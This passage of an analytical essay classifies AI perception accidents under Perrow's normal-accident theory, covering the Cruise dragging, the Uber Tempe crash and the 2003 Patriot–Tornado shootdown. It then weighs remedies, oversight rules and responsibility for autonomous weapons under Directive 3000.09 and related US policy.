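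Steps 2 and 4 are the best example in these accidents of what Perrow meant by an interaction. If the software had registered a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and the map error would not have mattered. If the map had been right, the car would already have been in an acceptable place to stop, so mistaking the impact for a side impact would probably have been harmless. The two errors had unrelated causes, a blocked view and a mistake in preparing the map, and they interacted only through the pull-over rule.

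Like the sheet metal at the Fermi reactor, the pull-over was a safety measure that contributed to an accident. It was intended to get a car out of traffic if it was damaged or could not interpret its situation.

Cruise's employees do not seem to have anticipated the combination. Koopman reports that some of them called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He rejects this as an excuse and argues that developers' opinions about which events are reasonable should not replace methodical safety engineering.

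On the evidence, the dragging was a system accident, though there is a case for component failure here too. Cruise had programmed an emergency stop for some collisions, so its designers must have known that driving on after hitting someone could be dangerous. Engineers also know that maps contain errors. But they could know both facts without seeing that a mislabeled lane edge could determine whether a car drives over an injured person.

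Remote assistants in Arizona had no chance to intervene. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Although one of them saw and heard the woman hit the car, Cruise's response team in San Francisco initially classed the event as a minor collision, and most of the company learned about the dragging from an engineer's message at 3:45 the next morning. This confusion badly damaged Cruise's relations with its regulators, but it came too late to affect the woman's injuries and doesn't help determine the type of accident.

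Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023, according to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that the fault could recur with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. So once engineers find a dangerous link, they can remove it from every car, even when the accident resulted from a rare combination of events.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

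Accidents of this kind can happen without a neural network. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar transmitters, so the battery's crew thought they were the target.

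The battery's computer classified objects by criteria that people had written. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) quotes a British minister who listed these "wide classification criteria" among the causes. A broad category makes the battery less likely to miss a real missile but more likely to mistake an aircraft for one. Designers of a trained classifier face the same tradeoff when they decide how high the score for "missile launcher" must be before a weapon may fire.

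A second safeguard should have caught the mistake. Military aircraft carry an IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponder, which answers a coded radio signal. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's IFF, although it appeared to the crew to be working normally. As with the valve light at Three Mile Island, the people who could have acted on the fault had no sign of it.

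The British inquiry found more than these two problems. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists eight contributory factors:

- the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles
- the rules of engagement for such missiles
- the battery's firing doctrine and its crew's training
- the battery's operation on its own
- the battery's IFF procedures
- the condition of the Tornado's IFF
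- the aircraft's route and the control of the airspace
- orders and instructions

Together, these factors cover most of Perrow's DEPOSE categories. The inquiry called the fourth factor "autonomous" operation because the battery was working separately from the wider air defense network, not because it fired without people. Other units therefore had less opportunity to correct its mistake.

The two governments described the accident differently. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause but that "no single cause was to blame". US Central Command, as reported in DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), said that the failure of the Tornado's transponder had caused the misidentification and that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The American account is close to a description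 of a component failure accident in which a British component failed. According to FlightGlobal, the British report treated the Patriot's criteria, rules, doctrine and training as key factors. Each side emphasized the other's equipment or procedures more than its own, which is a reason to be careful with any verdict from an organization that shares responsibility.

Under Perrow's definition, the strongest argument for calling this a component failure is that everyone involved knew of the danger. Armed forces use IFF because they know that radar operators can mistake friendly aircraft for enemies, and IFF equipment sometimes breaks. The designers could foresee that an aircraft with a broken transponder might be shot down if it also looked like a missile.

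But Three Mile Island would fail the same test, since most of its failures were familiar too. As in that accident, each safeguard covered the failure of the other, and neither the aircraft's crew nor the battery's had the information to see that both had failed. The battery's crew did not know what was happening, let alone why the label was wrong, because they believed that a missile was approaching. According to FlightGlobal, the British report called the circumstances "unique". "System accident" is therefore the better description, although the case is less clear than the Cruise dragging.

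With Leveson's accident model, which McCarthy applied to the shootdown in an MIT thesis, an analyst doesn't have to choose between component failure and system accident. The analyst asks why the controls on the danger were inadequate, so it doesn't matter whether anybody had anticipated how the failures combined.

Learned perception makes the weakness harder to find beforehand. An officer can read a written criterion and notice that a fast, descending aircraft might meet it. Nobody can read a network's weights this way, so engineers have to test the network to find its equivalent of an overly broad criterion. The hidden transponder fault, the isolated battery and the rules of engagement would have been just as dangerous with either kind of classifier.

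### The verdicts and the room for disagreement

| Accident | Failures counted | Anticipated? | Coupling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Six: wrong and changing labels, erased history, no expectation of crossing, restricted braking, factory braking off, inattentive operator | Mostly, by Uber | Loose for an attentive operator until the last seconds, then tight | Component failure accident, but disputable |
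| San Francisco, 2023 (the dragging) | Three: lost tracking, false side impact, map error | Not in combination | Very tight | System accident |
| Kuwait, 2003 | Eight contributory factors | Separately yes, in combination apparently not | Tight, since the crew believed a missile was approaching | System accident, but disputable |

The numbers in the second column depend on how one divides the system, so two analysts can agree on every entry in the timeline and still reach different numbers. An analyst who counts Uber's driving system as one component will find two failures in Tempe, the system's and the operator's, connected by a link that Uber had planned for. Another who counts the labeling and path prediction as separate components will find a harmful interaction between two parts that were each following their rules.

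They may also disagree about who had to anticipate the problem. Uber's trainers expected people to cross outside crosswalks, but its software made no provision for it. Uber had anticipated the problem if it is enough that someone in the company knew, but the answer is less certain if the people who wrote the prediction software had to know. The same difficulty arose with the unsent warning before Three Mile Island.

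A third disagreement is over whether an accident counts as a system accident only if the company was diligent. Uber had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety, so an analyst who required diligence would exclude the Tempe crash immediately. But careful engineers could have written the same rule for discarding the tracking history.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has criticized Perrow's category for being open to interpretation in this way. Downer replies that a normal accident is an ideal type, Max Weber's term for a deliberately simplified description that real cases match to different degrees. On this view, borderline cases don't count against the category, just as mixed economies don't count against the concept of a free market.

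The reply works for comparing accidents. The Cruise dragging can reasonably be ranked closer to the pure type than the Tornado, and the Tornado closer than Tempe. The reply helps much less when a court or an army needs a yes or no, for instance to decide whether a manufacturer can blame one faulty part. Hopkins's criticism is therefore a good reason not to attach legal or financial consequences to the label alone. The individual links in the chain of events are a firmer basis for a decision, since investigators can establish from records whether a rule erased the tracking history or a map was wrong.

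### Hidden dependence and lack of time

The three accidents have something in common that was missing from the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, where the failure to brake was the direct and obvious result of missing an obstacle. In Tempe, San Francisco and Kuwait, the wrong reading also determined which rule applied next:

- In Tempe, a new label erased Herzberg's earlier positions.
- In San Francisco, the side of the impact determined whether the car stayed where it was or drove on.
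- In Kuwait, the label "anti-radiation missile" brought the battery's self-defense rules into play.

Such dependence is easy to overlook because the usual tests do not measure it. An accuracy test would count Herzberg's label as wrong at each moment, whether it stayed the same or kept changing, so it would not reveal that the changes were harmful in themselves. Engineers could find this only by tracing every use other software makes of the label and asking what happens if the label is wrong, late or unstable. In Cruise's case, they would also have had to trace the use of the map.

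Dependence alone does not cause an accident if someone can step in. If the Cruise car had stayed still for ten seconds after its first stop, the remote assistants would have connected within five and could have kept it there. The side-impact classification and the map would still have been wrong, but neither error would have caused further harm. The car actually waited 0.05 seconds, about a hundredth of the time the assistants may have needed to connect.

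But a delay loosens the coupling only if the danger does not grow in the meantime. Uber's one-second delay was supposed to give the operator time to act, yet the car covered about 60 feet during that second, using up distance it needed for braking. Waiting was, however, the safest thing a stationary car with a person underneath could do.

The same two conditions apply to the weapon that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. If the label's only function is to permit or forbid a shot, hitting the bus is a component failure accident, no matter how poorly people understand the network. Suppose the label "missile launcher" also switches the weapon to a self-defense mode, in which it no longer waits for a reply from headquarters, so a faulty radio could go unnoticed. If nobody had realized that the label could hide a faulty radio, and the shot followed within a second, the same wrong label would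 have led to a system accident.

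## What does the answer change for weapons?

If an army treats the attack on the bus as a component failure, it will retrain or replace the classifier. If it sees a system accident, it will change what happens after the classifier produces a label. If it concludes that a reasonable belief was false, it will introduce new weapons more slowly and share records of what goes wrong. These remedies act at different points between the camera and the shot, so each removes only part of the danger.

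### One engagement chain

Suppose the weapon watches a road. Its camera takes several pictures a second, and the classifier labels every vehicle in each picture. A tracking program links each vehicle's labels into a track, which records where the vehicle has been and what it appears to be. If most labels in a track are "missile launcher", the firing program launches a missile. Fifty civilian vehicles pass each day, and the classifier mislabels ten of them, all buses on bare earth.

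To repair the component, engineers can photograph buses on dirt roads, retrain the network and test it on other pictures from the district. To loosen the coupling, they can make the firing program wait until a person has looked at the picture and approved the shot. Suppose the retrained network still mislabels 5 percent of these buses, and the person wrongly approves 5 percent of the false alarms:

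| Change | False alarms per day | Buses fired at per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Retraining | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A person approves each shot | 10 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.025 (one every 40 days) |

Retraining changes the labels and therefore the tracks, but the firing program still acts on any remaining wrong label as fast as before. The network may also make new kinds of errors in the next district. Approval by a person doesn't change the classifier, but it can stop the program from firing on a wrong label whatever the cause, including causes nobody thought to test for. But approval takes time, during which a real launcher may fire or drive away, and it doesn't help if the person's screen shows only the label. The figure for both remedies also assumes that the buses that still fool the network are no harder for a person to recognize, which may be optimistic.

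Engineers can also simplify the links. If the label "missile launcher" switches the weapon to a self-defense mode in which nobody would notice a faulty radio, they can stop the label from triggering that mode. The classifier will make as many mistakes as before, but they will no longer disable another safeguard. However, the weapon will respond more slowly to a real attack.

A stricter limit would let the label alert a crew or point a camera but never launch a missile. An army could also restrict where the weapon operates. In 2016, Scharre thought that militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in some places without civilians, such as undersea. The classifier may be no more accurate there, but a mistake would not hit a civilian bus. If a weapon has to fire within a second on a road that civilians use, an army cannot apply any of these limits, and Perrow's remaining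 advice would be not to build it.

Fielding weapons slowly limits how many of them make the same mistake before anybody notices, though it changes neither the network nor the firing program. Suppose each weapon carries six missiles, and commanders discover the problem only when the missiles run out, which takes less than a day. A hundred weapons would hit 600 buses, while five would hit 30. Slow fielding helps most when engineers hold a false belief they had no reason to test, such as the belief that extra radar images of some vehicles cannot make a network worse at recognizing others.

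Other units can learn about an error from shared incident records instead of discovering it themselves, provided the records include the picture, the label, the software version and the surroundings. Nobody could learn from an entry reading only "wrong target" that dirt roads were the problem.

### Where writers on military AI place the problem

According to Scharre, operators of an autonomous system must be able to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it fails if they are to control it. Better data and testing mainly help them predict its behavior, while looser coupling helps them correct its failures.

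The operator's role determines how much correction is possible. A semi-autonomous weapon stops and waits for approval. A supervised weapon carries on unless a person stops it, and with a fully autonomous weapon nobody can step in soon enough. Scharre adds that operators find it harder to predict a weapon's limits as it becomes more complex, because engineers cannot test every interaction within it and with its surroundings. This applies to a learned classifier, since nobody can tell from its weights which surroundings will mislead it.

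Scharre concludes that failures in complex systems are inevitable over a long enough time, but so are failures in simple parts. If a valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sticking each time it opens, the chance that it sticks at least once in 10,000 uses is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63 percent. So the inevitability of failure isn't evidence that a weapon is prone to system accidents in particular. Scharre's argument for human approval is stronger because it doesn't depend on the type of accident. A person who has to approve every shot can limit the damage whether the cause is a one-sided dataset or a strange combination of faults.

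The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is less confident that people can do this well. Its *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) cites aerospace research in which more automation sometimes increased users' workload and left them struggling to understand what the machine was doing. UNIDIR therefore considers teams of people and machines insufficient on their own to prevent unintended harm. The best reply is that recognizing a bus in a clear picture is much easier than working out the state of a whole aircraft. But a person who must approve hundreds of pictures a day may stop looking carefully.

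UNIDIR also argues that autonomous weapons would probably be complex and tightly coupled, and that such systems have accidents even with robust accountability procedures. Its examples include Chernobyl, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster. These examples are weak support for a claim about system accidents in Perrow's sense, because he did not apply the term to Chernobyl or *Challenger*.

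Maas (2018) argued for regulating AI with "normal AI accidents" in mind and expected the problem to be "particularly acute in military AI applications". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, quotes this prediction as an example of how scholars apply Perrow to the military. In Maas's favor, better pictures would not relieve some of the pressures he described, such as competition among developers. But a regulator who assumed that every misperception was a normal accident might neglect the many that better pictures would prevent.

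Ding's own objection is that accident theories start with what a military does with software after fielding it, although officials and contractors may have made the decisive choices years earlier. In a waterfall process, developers complete one stage after another, and soldiers first try the product near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design.

One of Ding's examples is a Patriot battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had a timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without restarting it. Ding concludes that the accident was not "normal", because people understood the cause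 and had a remedy.

This argument fits the bus well. Developers who collect pictures on asphalt without asking where the army will take the weapon make the same kind of mistake about its users. Distribution shift is then partly a procurement failure, and the army can address it by involving soldiers when it writes the training data requirements.

Perrow's defenders could reply that his list of components already includes design and procedures, so a bad procurement process is an early component failure. They could also object to Ding's test for a "normal" accident, because a memo had predicted Three Mile Island too, and a warning can exist without the designers and operators anticipating the accident.

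Ding's remedy also has a drawback. He recommends developing software in short cycles with frequent feedback from users, and cites software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift as a success. For a learned classifier, each cycle may involve retraining, which can change how the network classifies pictures it previously got right. The army would have to repeat the old tests and add new ones after every update.

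Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, looks instead to high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews. Researchers found that these organizations study near misses, treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough, and let any member halt operations. According to Scharre's later book, which Dietterich cites, the US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

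Dietterich also concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition by the police in South Wales. At 15 public events, the software helped them catch 234 wanted people but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of the alarms were false. Officers at an event could check each alarm carefully, which an officer with a body camera could not do while facing someone who may be armed.

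The weapon can also raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose it encounters 10,000 civilian vehicles and 20 launchers, mistakes 1 percent of the civilian vehicles for launchers, and recognizes 99 percent of the launchers. It will raise about 100 false alarms and 20 correct ones, so five out of six alarms will be false. A crew with a month to check the 120 vehicles may identify them reliably, but a crew that thinks a launcher is about to fire at it probably won't.

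The main theoretical objection to Dietterich comes from Perrow's side of the debate. As Ding explains, tightly coupled systems need central authority because small mishaps spread quickly, while complex systems need decisions by people on the spot who understand the details. An organization that needs both faces conflicting demands. Supporters of high-reliability organizations answer that authority can shift with the situation. That may work on a ship, but if a weapon fires within a second of a wrong label, nobody has time to use their authority. Dietterich's rule about where not to deploy AI is therefore more useful for such weapons than his advice on building a reliable team.

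### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It first appeared in 2012, and the current text took effect on January 25, 2023. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year and to update it within 90 days, by September 3. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

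One stated purpose of the 2023 directive is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. Reducing their probability is the usual remedy for component failures, and reducing their consequences can also help with system accidents. The 2012 version, as UNIDIR quotes it, counted a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed" as a failure. A classifier that works as trained but labels a bus as a launcher has failed by this definition, so its manufacturer could not argue that nothing went wrong. The definition also listed "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as a possible cause of failure.

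ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) summarizes the Defense Department's approach as extensive testing, reviews and oversight by management. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026), three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military uses it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an "urgent military need", but the defense law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

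The directive also requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but a person need not approve every shot. Basumallik and colleagues cite an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who says that a person may judge the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate by itself. People therefore exercise much of their judgment before the classifier has produced any label. That judgment is only as good as the commander's ability to predict what the network will do in those surroundings, and a distribution shift makes the network harder to predict.

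Other provisions help people understand and stop a weapon. The Department of Defense requires that trained operators can readily understand the controls, receive feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions off. It also calls for technology and data sources that are transparent to the relevant personnel and that those personnel can audit and explain. These measures could have helped at Three Mile Island, where an indicator light misled the operators. They would help less if a network mislabeled a bus while all the equipment correctly reported that it was working normally.

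The directive is based mostly on the assumption that failures are component failures. It relies on officials to find problems through testing and review before they field a weapon, and on commanders to know the conditions in which it works. Its rules on controls and deactivation make some provision for system accidents. The review slows fielding, but its purpose is to establish that a weapon is ready rather than to discover false beliefs by fielding a few weapons first.

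A draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense law would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee wants operators to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments", and a repository would hold reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

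The draft contains remedies for all three categories. Testing in realistic surroundings could reveal that the network confuses buses with launchers on dirt roads, manual control could stop a chain of surprises, and the repository could expose a false belief before it causes many accidents. The word "anticipated" still limits the testing, because testers can compare a weapon only with what somebody expected of it. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, while the draft would give the office more work. Congress may change these provisions before they become law.

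### Pressure to field weapons quickly

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions.

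The survey covers ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it does not show how common these gaps are. But monitoring after deployment is the best way to notice that a network's error rate has risen from 1 to 20 percent in a new district. Without it, an army will depend on reports from people who happen to see a mistaken strike.

An earlier GAO audit also found weaknesses before deployment. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout development. That finding supports Ding's argument that the danger begins in procurement. In April 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) called on federal agencies to collect and apply the lessons of their AI purchases.

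Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January 2026 speech that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He later announced a command for autonomous warfare, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the schedule for setting it up. Senator Ruben Gallego responded to the order to update Directive 3000.09 with a letter asking how the Pentagon would offset the risks if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment. He also asked about preventing friendly fire (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

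The argument for speed is serious because soldiers without a defense against drones are in danger while officials review one. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo intended to reform the Pentagon's historically lengthy approvals for such weapons. But the army could approve a weapon in weeks and still expand its use gradually, sending five to one district and studying their records before sending more. This would protect some soldiers early while limiting the number of weapons that could share an undiscovered flaw.

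Rules for autonomous weapons may also not cover classifiers that advise people. UNIDIR warned that the usual definition, a weapon that selects and attacks targets after launch, may be too narrow if software helps choose targets beforehand. Good Morning America (2026) reports that military image recognition in about 2019 could count the people in a drone picture. Newer models can also recognize that nobody was there the day before and that the people are standing next to a certain type of vehicle, and can almost write a first draft of an intelligence report.

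Such a draft gives an analyst more to check than a bare label, but an early mistake can also spread through it. If the model takes the bus for a launcher, it may describe the passengers as its crew and the bus stop as a firing position. An analyst could mistake the launcher, crew and firing position for three separate pieces of evidence, when they all depend on one wrong label. Engineers could loosen this link by showing which statements depend on which detections, and by showing the analyst the original picture before the draft.

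### Who is responsible

The Pentagon said in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This means an army cannot blame its software, but it does not settle who should answer for a flaw that the operator could not have known about. A crew that followed the manual and relied on an official error rate of 1 percent could not have predicted that the weapon would mislabel every bus on a dirt road.

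Calling the misperception a component failure directs attention to the people who made and tested the component. Investigators can ask whether the supplier delivered the pictures that the contract required, whether the testers tried dirt roads, and whether the army had told either of them where it would use the weapon. A great advantage of the category is that investigators can answer these questions.

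But the label can also shift blame to the crew. Ding notes that investigators often count software as failed only if it does not meet its written requirements. After the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy at first blamed the crew, arguing that the software had worked flawlessly. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. A classifier's manufacturer could use the same defense if the network met the error rate in its contract.

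Independent evidence of fault may also be hard to get. The Brennan Center warns that companies are taking a larger role in testing and overseeing military technology in which they have a financial stake. A company that both trains and tests a classifier would supply much of the evidence about its own fault.

After a system accident, everyone involved may have a reasonable excuse. In the example of the self-defense mode, the classifier's supplier can say its error rate was within the agreed limit, and the radio's supplier can say all radios fail occasionally. The officers who designed the mode can say they relied on both. After the Tornado shootdown, the British and American governments each emphasized the other side's equipment or procedures. If an inquiry concludes only that "the system failed", nobody has to change anything.

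That conclusion is avoidable, because people also choose the links. People decided that the label would switch on the self-defense mode and that the weapon would fire without waiting. Before fielding the weapon, the army can make a named official responsible for each such link and require that person to work out what happens if the label is wrong, late or unstable. It would be unfair to punish the official for failing to foresee every combination of faults, but reasonable to hold the official responsible for not doing this analysis.

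Current and proposed rules assign some of the responsibility for a weapon. The directive's two rounds of approval identify the senior officials who accepted the risk of the whole weapon. The House draft of the 2027 defense law, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force. Neither necessarily makes anyone responsible for the link between a label and a change of mode. The public also may not learn who approved a weapon, since officials have repeatedly declined to say which weapons had undergone the review (DefenseScoop, 2023).

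Holding people responsible can conflict with learning from mistakes. A crew member who expects punishment may not report that the weapon nearly fired on a bus. The repository in the Senate draft would then contain few near misses. An army could promise not to punish people for honest reports while letting investigators use the weapon's own records after a death.

Each report would also change who is responsible for the next accident. Before anybody knew that this network mislabeled buses on dirt roads, an official might have had an excuse for sending it to a district with dirt roads. Once the repository contains three such cases, an official who sends the same version there is taking a known risk.
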